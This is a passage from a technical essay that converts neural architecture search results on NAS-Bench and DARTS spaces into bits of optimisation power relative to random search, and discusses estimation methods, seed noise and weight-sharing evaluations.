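A local-search run that reaches the best design has a tail fraction of 1/15,625, so its optimisation power is 13.9 bits in either version.

The first round of a run tests the starting design and its 24 neighbours. After a move, four of the new design's 24 neighbours have already been tested (the old design and the three others that differ from it only at the connection just changed), so each later round adds about 20 designs. A denoised run therefore tests about 25 + 20 × 4.36 = 112 designs, and a standard run about 25 + 20 × 3.97 = 104.

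Random search scores about log₂ 112 + 0.83 = 7.6 bits with the first budget and 7.5 bits with the second. Calculating the speed-up also requires the success rate. Only 47.4% of denoised runs succeed, so restarting until one does takes 112/0.474 = 237 evaluations on average, compared with 15,625 for random search.

| | Denoised | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimisation power of a successful run | 13.9 bits | 13.9 bits |
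| Bits above random search, successful run | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Average evaluations to reach the best design | 237 | 1,556 |
| Speed-up over random search | 66 | 10 |

Local search seems to do slightly better with more noise if only successful runs are counted, because those runs are shorter. The speed-up also counts failed runs, and it is much lower with more noise. Both speed-ups would halve if random search never tested the same design twice.

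Calculating the average score over all runs would require the ranks of the other local optima, which White and colleagues don't list, but we can bound the average for three denoised runs in a row. At least one of the three reaches the best design with probability 1 − 0.526³ = 85.4%. If the sets of three that miss it scored nothing, the average would be 0.854 × 13.9 = 11.9 bits. If they always returned the second-best design, it would be 13.8 bits. Random search with the same 337 evaluations scores about 9.2 bits, so local search scores between 2.7 and 4.6 bits more.

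These figures leave out the extra training that denoising requires. Each evaluation averages three trainings, so the 237 evaluations amount to about 710 trainings. That is still less than half of the 1,556 that the standard version needs, which suggests that repeated training can reduce the total. Noise also makes it less likely that the best entry in the table is the best network.

The results from Wen and colleagues convert to bits more directly. With 2,000 draws, random search scores log₂ 2,000 + 0.83 = 11.8 bits when designs are ranked by the validation accuracy the search sees. By definition, this is zero bits above random search. Exhaustive search scores the full 18.7 bits, but it is also zero bits above a random search that tests every design without repeats. The extra 6.9 bits require 212 times as many trainings and add 0.52 points of test accuracy, or less than 0.08 points per bit.

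### The probability of surpassing random search

Yu and colleagues come closest to reporting optimisation power. Alongside accuracy, they give the probability that a search's best result surpasses random search, which they calculate from its rank r among r_max architectures:

p = 1 − (1 − r/r_max)ⁿ

Here n is the number of runs. This formula seems to contain a mistake. If rank 1 is the best, r/r_max is the tail fraction, and (1 − r/r_max)ⁿ is the probability that all n random draws are worse than the result. One minus that, 1 − (1 − r/r_max)ⁿ, is the probability that random search does at least as well. Higher values are better in the paper's tables, so the intended formula is probably (1 − r/r_max)ⁿ.

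In the standing example, a search trains 50 designs and finds one with a tail fraction of 1/256. The corrected formula gives (255/256)⁵⁰ = 82%, which matches the earlier finding that about one random search in six would do as well. For other scores, the probability of surpassing 50 random draws is:

| Optimisation power | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 4 bits | 4.0% |
| 6 bits | 45.5% |
| 8 bits | 82.2% |
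| 10 bits | 95.2% |
| 13.9 bits | 99.7% |

Once the probability is high, each further bit roughly halves its distance from 100%. That distance is about one divided by the speed-up, so its negative base-2 logarithm is roughly the speed-up in bits. For random search's own results, the probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it averages 50%, which is a convenient reference point.

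Yu and colleagues used this score on NAS-Bench-101 to compare ways of sharing weights between architectures whose layers have different widths. Three existing methods scored 0.391, 0.546 and 0.865, the first two close to what chance would give. Their own method, which splits the space so that the widths stay fixed, scored 0.949.

Converting 0.949 into bits requires the value of n. If n is 3, the number of times each experiment was repeated, the tail fraction is 1 − 0.949^(1/3) = 0.0173, and the score is 5.9 bits. If n is 200, the number of architectures each search samples, the score is 11.9 bits. Anyone publishing such a probability should therefore also state the rank and n.

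### The ceiling effect

A search that finds the best architecture gets the maximum score, however many evaluations it took. Local search that restarts until it finds the best architecture scores 13.9 bits with zero regret on both versions of NAS-Bench-201. The two results differ only in the average number of evaluations, which is 237 on one version and 1,556 on the other.

Random search keeps improving with larger budgets, so the most that any search could score above it shrinks even before any search reaches the ceiling. The table shows this maximum lead.

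| Evaluations | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.5 bits | 11.2 bits |
| 300 | 4.9 bits | 9.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 3.3 bits | 7.9 bits |

At 1,000 evaluations on NAS-Bench-201, a perfect search and a mediocre one can differ by only a few bits. Small budgets therefore distinguish search strategies better on this benchmark. For large budgets, the number of evaluations needed to reach a fixed rank is a more useful measure to report.

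A small space may also favour strategies that don't work in larger ones. White, Nolen and Savani (2020) reported in *Local Search is State of the Art for NAS Benchmarks*, an earlier workshop version of their study, that local search came first on NAS-Bench-101 and all three datasets of NAS-Bench-201. On the DARTS space, it reached test errors of 3.93% and 3.49% in two trials, worse than random search's 3.29%. A design there has 136 neighbours instead of 24, and in the second trial 100 evaluations were too few to finish one round. They suggested that the benchmarks might be too small to evaluate NAS algorithms properly. Their later success with local search on NAS-Bench-301, which also covers the DARTS space, weakens that conclusion, though that search used predicted accuracies with the noise averaged out.

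*NATS-Bench* (2020) extends the tables with a second search space, which varies the size of the architecture instead of the wiring of the cell. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* still uses both original benchmarks as test problems for Bayesian optimisation. Dong and Yang found that regularised evolution beat REINFORCE, which beat random search, and the same order held on NAS-Bench-101. Both benchmarks contain only small image classifiers, so this agreement is weak evidence about searches for the much larger networks that NAS researchers now design.

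## Can the score be estimated when the space is too large to test?

The DARTS space contains roughly 10¹⁸ architectures, too many to train. The space of NAS-Bench-NLP, a benchmark for networks that process language, contains 10⁵³, and *Multi-conditioned Graph Diffusion for Neural Architecture Search* (2024) reports that 14,322 of them have been trained. Researchers therefore have to estimate the tail fraction in such spaces. Plain sampling assumes very little but needs a huge number of trainings, while the other methods need fewer trainings but assume more. The papers behind those other methods don't score architecture searches in bits, so the conversions below are calculated from the papers' figures or from invented examples.

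### Plain sampling

The simplest method is to train N random architectures and count how many do at least as well as the search's result. If the tail fraction is u, the probability that none of them does is (1 − u)ᴺ, which is about 5% when u = 3/N. So if none does, the tail fraction is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, and the score is at least log₂(N/3) bits.

In the running example, where the tail fraction is 1/256, a sample of 200 random designs has a 46% chance of containing no match. Finding none would put the tail fraction below 1.5%, which is enough to establish only 6.1 of the search's 8 bits. The table shows how much training time it would take to establish higher scores, using the average of 32 minutes that Wen and colleagues reported for training one CIFAR-10 network.

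| Bits certified | Random trainings without a match | Time on one chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.1 | 200 | 4 days |
| 10 | 3,072 | 68 days |
| 20 | 3.1 million | 190 years |
| 40 | 3.3 trillion | 200 million years |

A search that truly scores 20 bits would usually fail the 20-bit test, because 3.1 million random draws would include a match 95% of the time. A search would need a true score of about 22 bits to have even odds of passing. The test also takes many more trainings than the search itself. Random search with 50 trainings averages 6.49 bits, and certifying that score takes about 270 random trainings.

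Yang and colleagues trained 214 random DARTS architectures, enough to certify a score of at most 6.2 bits. In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020), Zela, Siems and colleagues trained 23,746 architectures from random search in the same space. A design that beat all of them would have a certified score of 13.0 bits, while the maximum for a space of 10¹⁸ architectures is 59.8 bits.

levin noted that this kind of sampling can only give lower bounds, and that for a good agent random sampling will never produce a match. Estimating the tail fraction itself is harder still. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, give the relative variance of the estimate as (1 − P)/(NP), where P is the true probability. An error of about 10% therefore takes around 100/P draws, or 100 million for a 20-bit result.

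Plain sampling works well when good results are common. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used it to measure what share of hyperparameter settings bring a language model's loss (its prediction error) within 0.1 of the best achievable. The share rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. Reaching that standard therefore scores 3.7 bits for the smaller models and 1.8 bits for the larger ones.

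### Rare-event sampling

Importance sampling draws good designs more often than the baseline would and weights each draw to correct for this. Suppose only the four best of 1,024 architectures match the search's result, and all four belong to a family of 64. Uniform sampling picks from this family one time in 16. A biased generator that picks from it half the time does so eight times as often, so each draw from the family counts as an eighth of a draw. In 200 biased draws, an average of 6.25 match the search's result. Dividing by 8 and then by 200 gives 1/256, the correct tail fraction. With 200 uniform draws, the average would be only 0.78 matches.

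Importance sampling works only if the generator's bias favours every region that contains good architectures. Cérou and Guyader warn that it can do much worse than plain sampling when a rare event has two or more likely ways of happening. If the generator almost never draws from one family of good architectures, the estimated tail fraction will usually be too small and the score too high.

Multilevel splitting, which dates from the 1950s, needs less advance knowledge. It breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones, such as the probability of reaching the top half, then the probability of reaching the top quarter given the top half, and so on. For architectures, it could work like this:

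1. Train 100 random designs and set the first level at their median accuracy.
2. Discard the designs below the level, and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are 100 again.
3. Make a random change to each design, such as swapping one operation, and train the result. Keep the change if the new design still reaches the level, and undo it otherwise. Repeat this several times so that the copies spread out.
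4. Set the next level at the median of the new group and return to step 2. Stop when the next level would be above the accuracy of the search's result.

Each level halves the tail fraction, which adds 1 bit to the score. If the group has passed ten levels and 70 of its 100 designs match the search's result, the tail fraction is 0.7/2¹⁰ and the score is 10.5 bits. (Cérou and Guyader suggest keeping three quarters of the group at each level, which adds 0.42 bits per level instead.) With ten changes per design at each level, measuring a 20-bit score takes about 20,000 trainings, while certifying it by plain sampling takes 3.1 million. The standard error would be about 0.6 bits if the designs at each level were independent.

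The samples aren't fully independent, because many are altered copies of the same survivors. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) points out that splitting in principle requires knowing how to sample from all outcomes above a level, which Step 3 only approximates. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes an estimator that is correct on average when the levels are fixed in advance. Cérou and Guyader prove that, for large samples, choosing the levels along the way is as precise as placing them optimally beforehand, but their proof assumes a continuous space, and a list of architectures is discrete.

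Small changes may also fail to lead from one family of good designs to another. When Zela and colleagues mapped their DARTS architectures, some of the good ones formed separate clusters, mostly outside the main cloud. If the group of 100 loses all its designs from one cluster early, the search may never return to that cluster.

Splitting is itself a form of evolutionary search, since it copies the best designs and mutates them. It can measure a search's score only if it reaches designs as good as the one the search found. levin recommended rare-event sampling for cases where a better optimiser than the one under test is available, and linked this to the intuition that "you need to be at least about as smart as the agent" to measure it. In NAS, splitting could therefore score a weak search with little compute, but might never reach the results of the best searches.

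### Predicting accuracy instead of measuring it

A surrogate benchmark replaces training with a model that predicts each design's accuracy. Zela and colleagues built one, NAS-Bench-301, for the DARTS search space. They trained about 60,000 architectures on CIFAR-10 and fitted several kinds of prediction model to the results. Random search supplied 23,746 of the architectures, and most of the others came from nine other search methods. Because a prediction takes almost no compute, a researcher could draw a billion designs and count those whose predicted accuracy matches the search's result.

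A surrogate's predictions can be more accurate than single measurements. On NAS-Bench-101, Zela and colleagues fitted a surrogate to one training run per architecture and used it to predict the average of the other two runs. Its mean error was 0.34 points, compared with 0.45 for using the first run as the prediction. The surrogate does better because it combines evidence from similar architectures, which reduces the noise from random seeds.

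But optimisation power depends on the best designs, which are the hardest to rank. For each search method, Zela and colleagues fitted their surrogates without that method's data, then tested them on its designs. The rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was about 0.8 for designs from regularised evolution, but below 0.6 for those from BANANAS, which mostly picks good designs. Fitting only on random designs avoids favouring any search method, but made the predictions less accurate among good designs.

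A small surrogate error among the best designs can change the score by several bits. Suppose the true accuracies in a large space follow a normal distribution with a mean of 97.0% and a standard deviation of 0.20 points. A design with 97.8% accuracy is four standard deviations above the mean, so it scores 14.9 bits. If the surrogate overestimates the accuracy of every good design by 0.1 points, the count also includes designs with a true accuracy of 97.7%, and the score falls to 12.1 bits. The same error at the average accuracy would lower the score by less than half a bit.

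The score can also come out too high. Zela and colleagues built a second surrogate for FBNet, a space of about 10²¹ designs, and its predictions explained 84% of the variation in accuracy among random architectures. Predictions that explain only part of the variation usually vary less than the real accuracies, so the surrogate predicts too few extreme accuracies. If the unexplained 16% were all real differences between designs, a true score of 14.9 bits would be estimated as 17.3. Some of that 16% is seed noise, so the overestimate would be smaller.

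Researchers can avoid this mismatch by running the search on the surrogate too and using predicted accuracy for both the result and the count. The score is then accurate for the surrogate's predictions but may not hold for real networks.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

Another approach is to train a moderate number of random designs, fit a curve to the best results, and extend it to levels that none of them reached. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derived such a curve for hyperparameters. Close to the best setting, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it. Settings whose loss is within a gap g of the best therefore lie in a region whose width is proportional to √g. In γ dimensions, the volume of that region is proportional to g to the power γ/2. The fraction of random settings with a loss of y or less is then

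F(y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

Here α is the best possible loss, β sets the scale, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which leaves out those that make no difference near the optimum. Taking the negative logarithm gives the optimisation power:

OP = (γ/2) × log₂((β − α)/(y − α))

Halving the gap to the best possible loss adds γ/2 bits to the score. This connects the score to regret, which is the same gap measured in accuracy.

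The full version of the curve treats seed noise as a separate, normally distributed term. Lourie and colleagues tested it with 1,024 training runs in each of three settings: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning another, and training an image classifier. The curve closely fitted the best third to half of the results. They also extended the curve from only 48 runs, which gave much narrower confidence bands than methods that assume no shape for the curve.

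Small errors in the fit matter more the further the curve extends. Suppose β − α is 1 point and a search gets within 1/32 of a point of the best possible result. The score is 10 bits if γ is 4, but 15 bits if γ is 6. If the estimate of α is wrong by 1/32 of a point, the estimated gap may double, which lowers the score by 2 bits when γ is 4. It may also shrink to zero, which makes the score infinite.

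The derivation also assumes settings that vary smoothly, such as the size of each training step. An operation in a cell is either a convolution or a pooling step, with nothing in between, so there is no reason to expect the same curve. Hazen and colleagues found sudden jumps in the corresponding curve for random computer programs, which a smooth fit would miss. Even for hyperparameters, researchers may need a new fit for each size of network. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that γ fell towards 1 as models grew, and they could not consistently model the loss across sizes.

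### Estimating active information from repeated runs

To calculate active information, researchers need the search's hit rate, and Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer give two ways to estimate it from n independent runs. The simpler one uses the fraction q of runs that hit the target. For large n, the standard error of the active information is

1.44 × √((1 − q)/(qn)) bits

If the target is the four best of 1,024 architectures and five of ten runs hit it, the estimate is 7 bits with a standard error of 0.46, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.1 to 7.9 bits. If each run trains 50 designs, random search with the same budget hits this target 17.8% of the time, so it has only about a 2% chance of five or more hits in ten runs. Five hits in ten runs are therefore reasonable evidence that the search does better than random search. Two hits in three runs would be much weaker evidence, because random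 search has about an 8% chance of doing at least that well.

When no run hits the target, this estimate is minus infinity. The second method can still give a finite answer, because it uses the quality of every result. It assumes that the results follow the paper's model of partial optimisation, which exponentially tilts the baseline distribution by the factor e^(θf(x)). It picks the θ that makes the observed results most probable, which is also the θ at which the tilted distribution has the same average quality as the results. It then calculates the hit rate from that distribution.

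If eight states numbered 0 to 7 are equally likely, the target is state 7, and four runs all return state 6, the first method gives minus infinity. The second method finds the tilt with an average of 6. That tilt would reach state 7 about 49% of the time, so the method estimates 1.98 bits. But if the search always stops at state 6, its true hit rate is zero, and more runs would not correct the estimate. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer therefore prefer the second method when hits are rare and the first when there are enough of them, since the first makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

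Both methods need the baseline probability of the target. If that probability is uncertain, Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer use the largest plausible value, which gives a lower bound on the active information. They can estimate the baseline if they also have a sample of random outcomes and know the general form of the distribution. For a large architecture space, that form is usually unknown, so the limits of plain sampling still apply.

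### Seed noise

All these estimates depend on measured accuracies, and a search that keeps the design with the highest measurement tends to pick one whose measurement was too high by chance. Zela and colleagues trained 500 DARTS architectures with five seeds each and found an average standard deviation of 0.16 points. The noise tended to be smaller for the best architectures, but a single training run still could not rank them reliably.

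In the earlier example, true accuracies have a mean of 97.0% and a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Adding seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 points raises the standard deviation of measured accuracies to √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25 points. Real differences account for 0.04/0.0625 = 64% of the variance, so on average 64% of a design's measured lead over the mean is real and the other 36% disappears when someone retrains the design with new seeds.

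| Measured accuracy | Apparent score | Average accuracy on retraining | Score for that true accuracy | Bits lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97.50% | 5.5 bits | 97.32% | 4.2 bits | 1.3 |
| 97.75% | 9.5 bits | 97.48% | 6.9 bits | 2.6 |
| 98.00% | 14.9 bits | 97.64% | 10.5 bits | 4.4 |

The apparent score ranks a design's measured accuracy among the measured accuracies of random designs, and the corrected score does the same with true accuracies. The correction removes more bits from results with higher apparent scores. These figures apply to random search, however many designs it tries. A search that concentrates on a good region would lose fewer bits, because its candidates are better than average.

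Retraining the winner with new seeds removes the bias but leaves some uncertainty. Five new runs that average 97.64% have a standard error of 0.07 points. Moving the average by one standard error in either direction gives a score between 8.9 and 12.3 bits.

The measured accuracies of the random designs are noisy too. If each design has had only one training run, some will match the winner's retrained accuracy by luck. In the example, ranking 97.64% among single measurements gives 7.6 bits instead of 10.5. This understates the score, so it can be used as a lower bound. For a closer estimate, researchers could also retrain the random designs that come near the winner, or model the noise separately as Lourie, He and Cho do.

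### What a study should report

A study should report the winner's accuracy after retraining, with the number of new seeds, separately from the accuracy that led the search to choose that design. It should also state how it drew the random designs, how many it trained and how many matched the winner. If one random design in 200 matches, the estimated score is 7.6 bits, but the exact 95% interval runs from 5.2 to 12.9. Reporting only the 7.6 would greatly overstate the result's precision.

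Readers also need to know how many independent searches were run, including the unsuccessful ones. Random search's score has a standard deviation of about 1.8 bits between runs. If another search varies as much, its average score has a standard error of about 1.0 bits after three runs and 0.6 after ten. It would take about six runs to distinguish an average lead of 1.5 bits over random search from zero. More runs don't reduce the error from the random sample, because every run is compared with the same 200 designs.

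Repeating a search with real training often takes too much compute. Zela and colleagues ran each of their searches on the DARTS space only once with real training, because a single run took 115 GPU-days, and used the surrogate for the repetitions. A study that does the same should report the surrogate score and the real-training score separately, since the two scores' errors have different causes.

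## Do searches in large spaces beat random search?

When a space is too large for researchers to train every design in it, they can still compare a search with random designs from the same space. Several groups did this between 2017 and 2019, and their results seem to conflict. Evolution and reinforcement learning beat random search when they trained thousands of candidates separately. The weight-sharing methods that followed use less compute, but often did little better than a design picked at random. Part of the conflict arises because the studies meant different things by "random".

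### The average draw and the best draw

Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, distinguish random search from random sampling, which draws a single architecture and returns it untested. A single draw averages 1.44 bits of optimisation power, while the best of 100 draws averages 7.48 bits. A method that scores 4 bits therefore beats random sampling easily but loses to random search that trains 100 architectures.

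They recommend comparing every method with both the average random draw and random search. If the average draw is already good, the search space and the training recipe account for much of the performance. Random search should run for as long as the method under test and evaluate its candidates in the same way.

Random sampling is a very weak baseline for a search that trains 20,000 networks, but a reasonable one for a single run of DARTS. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, one DARTS search on CIFAR-10 took about 1 GPU-day, and fully training a final network took about 1.5. With the compute used by one DARTS search, random search could not fully train even one extra network.

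### Searches that train every candidate

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) compared reinforcement learning with random search in the NASNet space, using equal computing resources for each. After short training runs on CIFAR-10, the best network from reinforcement learning was over 1 percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. Average accuracy was also higher for reinforcement learning across the top five and the top 25 networks, so its lead did not depend on a single network.

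Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) added evolution to the comparison in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. They ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each in the NASNet space, with the same code for building and training networks. Each run trained 20,000 small networks, which took about seven days on 450 GPUs. In each cycle, their algorithm, the regularised evolution described earlier, picks 25 of its 100 networks at random, trains a slightly changed copy of the most accurate of those, and discards the oldest of the 100. A design therefore lasts only if its copies also train well, which limits the influence of a single lucky training run.

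Evolution and reinforcement learning reached about the same final accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution improved faster, reaching half of the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time. Real and colleagues did not quantify the speed difference further because it would depend on the target accuracy they chose. They also enlarged the top networks from each run and trained them for much longer. The evolved networks were still more accurate than those from random search and needed a similar amount of computation per prediction.

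Random search with 20,000 trainings averages 15.1 bits, so evolution and reinforcement learning probably scored more than that when designs are ranked by accuracy in the short trainings. The maximum for the NASNet space's 10³⁵ architectures is 116 bits. We don't know how far above 15.1 bits the two methods scored, because converting their lead in accuracy to bits requires knowing how quickly designs become rarer as accuracy rises above that of the best random ones.

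The budget also leaves out tuning. Before the comparison, Real and colleagues tried five configurations of evolution and eight learning rates for reinforcement learning, whereas random search has almost nothing to tune. If evolution's five tuning runs had all been full-length, counting them would multiply its budget by six, and random search's expected score at that larger budget would be 2.6 bits higher.

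### Giving random search the same shortcuts

Few researchers had the compute for 20,000 trainings per run, and weight sharing soon became the usual alternative. The papers that introduced weight-sharing methods used weak random baselines. ENAS, which combines reinforcement learning with weight sharing, was compared with one random architecture. The DARTS paper used eight random architectures on the Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, and 24 on CIFAR-10.

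Li and Talwalkar ran random search with about as much compute as DARTS and tried two ways to use it efficiently. One was early stopping. They trained each design for one pass through the data, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this selection up to a maximum of 300 passes per design. This let them test over 300 designs on the Penn Treebank in 2 GPU-days and over 700 on CIFAR-10 in 9 GPU-days.

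With weight sharing, each training step updates the weights of one randomly chosen architecture inside the supernet. The program then uses the shared weights to evaluate thousands of random architectures and picks the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this search four times, trained the four winners from scratch, and kept the best one.

The table shows test results, and lower is better in both columns. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word.

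| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over several trainings of the final network, except the ENAS figure, which is a single best result. The comparable best result for random search with early stopping is 2.85%.

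A stronger random baseline removed most of DARTS's apparent lead, and whether any of it remains depends on the dataset. On the Penn Treebank, a repeat of random search with weight sharing reached 56.5, so one of its two results is better than DARTS's 55.7 and 55.9 and the other is worse. On CIFAR-10, six independent runs gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, averaging 2.92%, and both DARTS results are better than all six. If the methods were equally good, that would happen one time in 28, so DARTS may have a real advantage of about 0.15 points.

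This comparison isolates the effect of the search strategy fairly well, because both methods use a supernet and similar compute. It suggests that DARTS's gradient-based strategy adds few bits to what random proposals achieve with shared weights. It does not give either method's score, which would require a sample of fully trained random designs.

Li and Talwalkar came close to proposing that calculation. They suggest reporting a method's "multiple of random search", which is how many times as much compute random search would need to do as well. This is the speed-up used earlier. They add in a footnote that the accuracy distribution of random architectures could, in principle, be used to convert a weight-sharing result into an equivalent number of evaluated architectures. That number is the random-equivalent budget, and its logarithm is the optimisation power.

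Li and Talwalkar also examined whether other researchers could repeat published searches. Exact repetition requires the search code, the training code, a record of any tuning and the random seeds. None of the 12 recent conference papers they checked supplied all four. Six released both kinds of code, but none of those six released its seeds. Even with ENAS's published architecture and code, Li and Talwalkar could not reach the reported perplexity of 56.3.

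### Searches against single random draws

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran each search method ten times with different seeds, then trained the ten resulting architectures and ten randomly drawn ones from scratch. They call this baseline random search, but it is random sampling in Lindauer and Hutter's terms. Besides ENAS and DARTS, they tested NAO, which learns to predict accuracy from a numerical description of the architecture, and BayesNAS, which prunes a supernet with Bayesian methods.

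| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Best CIFAR-10 run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.48 ± 0.18% | 96.74% |
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.76 ± 0.10% | 96.95% |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62 ± 0.23% | 96.80% |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86 ± 0.17% | 97.10% |
| BayesNAS | not tested | 95.99 ± 0.25% | 96.41% |

They conclude that the methods perform about as well as random selection on average, which is right for text but too harsh for images. On text, NAO was significantly worse than random and the other two were indistinguishable from it. On images, their own significance tests show that if there were no real difference, leads over random as large as those of ENAS and NAO would occur about 1% of the time or less. ENAS's average run also matched the best of the ten random draws, and NAO's exceeded it.

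Ten random networks are too few to measure NAO's score precisely. NAO's average accuracy is higher than all ten, which shows with 95% confidence only that the score is at least 1.9 bits. That average is 2.1 standard deviations above the random mean, which corresponds to 5.8 bits if random accuracies are normally distributed. But ten networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 points, which would make the score 10 bits, to 0.33 points, which would make it 3.

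NAS-Bench-101 avoids this problem because it provides exact ranks. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues ran each method on it ten times and reported the rank of the best result among all 423,624 architectures. They also repeated ENAS and NAO without weight sharing, taking each candidate's accuracy from the benchmark's table. The bits below are calculated from their ranks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Rank of best run | Optimisation power of best run |
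| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENAS | 91.83% | 96,939 | 2.1 bits |
| DARTS | 92.21% | 57,079 | 2.9 bits |
| NAO | 92.59% | 19,552 | 4.4 bits |
| ENAS without weight sharing | 93.54% | 4,610 | 6.5 bits |
| NAO without weight sharing | 93.08% | 3,543 | 6.9 bits |

The best of ten random draws averages 4.2 bits. With weight sharing, only NAO reaches that level, and the network it returned always came from the pool of random architectures it started with. Without weight sharing, both methods do much better than ten draws. But random search would also average 6.9 bits with 67 lookups, or about seven per run. Searches like ENAS and NAO normally use far more than seven, so random search with the same number of lookups would probably score higher.

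The paper also gives each method's probability of surpassing random search, using the formula that seemed to contain a mistake in the later paper by Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann. The reported values, from 7% for ENAS to 92% for NAO without weight sharing, match the corrected formula, (1 − r/r_max)ⁿ, where n is the number of runs, 10. If the later paper counts n in the same way, its probability of 0.949 corresponds to 5.9 bits, not 11.9.

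### How weight sharing scrambles the ranking

To find out why the methods did so poorly, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues built a text-model space with only 32 architectures. Training each one ten times took around 5,000 GPU-hours in total and gave them a reliable ranking. ENAS returned the same mediocre architecture in all ten of its runs. DARTS never found one of the top five, and no method found the best.

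They then trained the 32 architectures with shared weights and compared the two rankings. The average Kendall tau was −0.004, so the shared weights carried essentially no information about which architectures were better. In NAS-Bench-101, tau fell as the cells grew, from 0.441 for four-node cells to 0.195 for seven-node cells. A tau of 0.195 means the shared weights put about 40% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing.

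We can estimate what such errors do to a search's score. Suppose a program judges 1,000 random designs with shared weights and returns the one that looks best. Suppose also that the shared-weight accuracies and the true accuracies follow a joint normal distribution. The expected scores are then:

| Kendall tau | Pairs in the wrong order | Expected optimisation power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 10.8 bits |
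| 0.441 | 28% | 6.1 bits |
| 0.195 | 40% | 3.1 bits |
| 0 | 50% | 1.4 bits |

At a tau of 0.195, using the supernet to pick the best of 1,000 candidates works about as well as fully training four or five and keeping the best. Such a search would look much like random sampling in an experiment with ten runs. It could still be worthwhile if training the supernet takes less compute than training those four or five networks.

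Other shortcuts cause similar errors. DARTS searches with a network of 8 cells and then builds a final network of 20. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures at different depths and found a tau of only 0.54 between the rankings. Short training runs can also misrank networks. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, the network that ranked first of four after 100 passes came last after 600.

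### Improvement over the average architecture

Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the method's own space, and trained all of them with the method's own recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement, the percentage gain in average accuracy of the searched architectures over the random ones.

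Both groups use the same search space and training recipe, so neither the space nor the recipe can explain the difference. The three datasets besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 cover sports scenes, indoor scenes and flowers.

| Method | Improvement on CIFAR-10 | Average improvement on the other four datasets | Datasets where it beat random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 0.74% | −1.27% | 1 of 5 |
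| PDARTS | 0.52% | 0.78% | 5 of 5 |
| NAO | 0.44% | −0.93% | 1 of 5 |
| StacNAS | 0.43% | 0.79% | 4 of 5 |
| DARTS | 0.32% | 0.11% | 4 of 5 |
| MANAS | 0.18% | 0.58% | 4 of 5 |
| ENAS | 0.01% | −0.54% | 4 of 5 |
| NSGANET | −0.48% | 1.32% | 4 of 5 |

In 13 of the 40 cases, the searched networks were worse on average than random ones. The median improvement was 0.24%. Only PDARTS, a later version of DARTS that searches in stages, did better than random on all five datasets. CNAS had the largest improvement on CIFAR-10 and was worse than random on the other four. Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because researchers tune their methods on CIFAR-10 and the settings don't transfer to other datasets. They add that none of the papers reported how long that tuning took.

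To convert a relative improvement to bits, we also need to know how much random designs vary. For DARTS on CIFAR-10, we can estimate this from the 214 random architectures described earlier. A relative improvement of 0.32% is about 0.31 percentage points, or 1.3 of their standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, about one random draw in 11 would do as well, so the score is 3.5 bits. The average of eight random networks has a standard error of 0.08 points, and shifting the average by one standard error either way gives a score between 2.7 and 4.5 bits.

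One laboratory's random sample is an unreliable baseline for another's search. Random architectures from the DARTS space averaged 97.03% in Yang and colleagues' experiments but 96.48% in Yu, Sciuto and colleagues'. That gap of 0.55 points is larger than nearly all the gains from searching. NAO averaged 96.86% in Yu, Sciuto and colleagues' study, which is well above the random average there but below Yang and colleagues' random average.

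Relative improvement can also mislead when a space contains some very bad networks, because they pull down the average. The average accuracy in NAS-Bench-101 is 90.93%, with a standard deviation of 5.84 points. ENAS averaged 91.83% there, a relative improvement of 1.0%, which would be among the better results in Yang and colleagues' tests. Yet 23% of the architectures in the space were at least as good as the best from ENAS's ten runs.

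### Replies and later results

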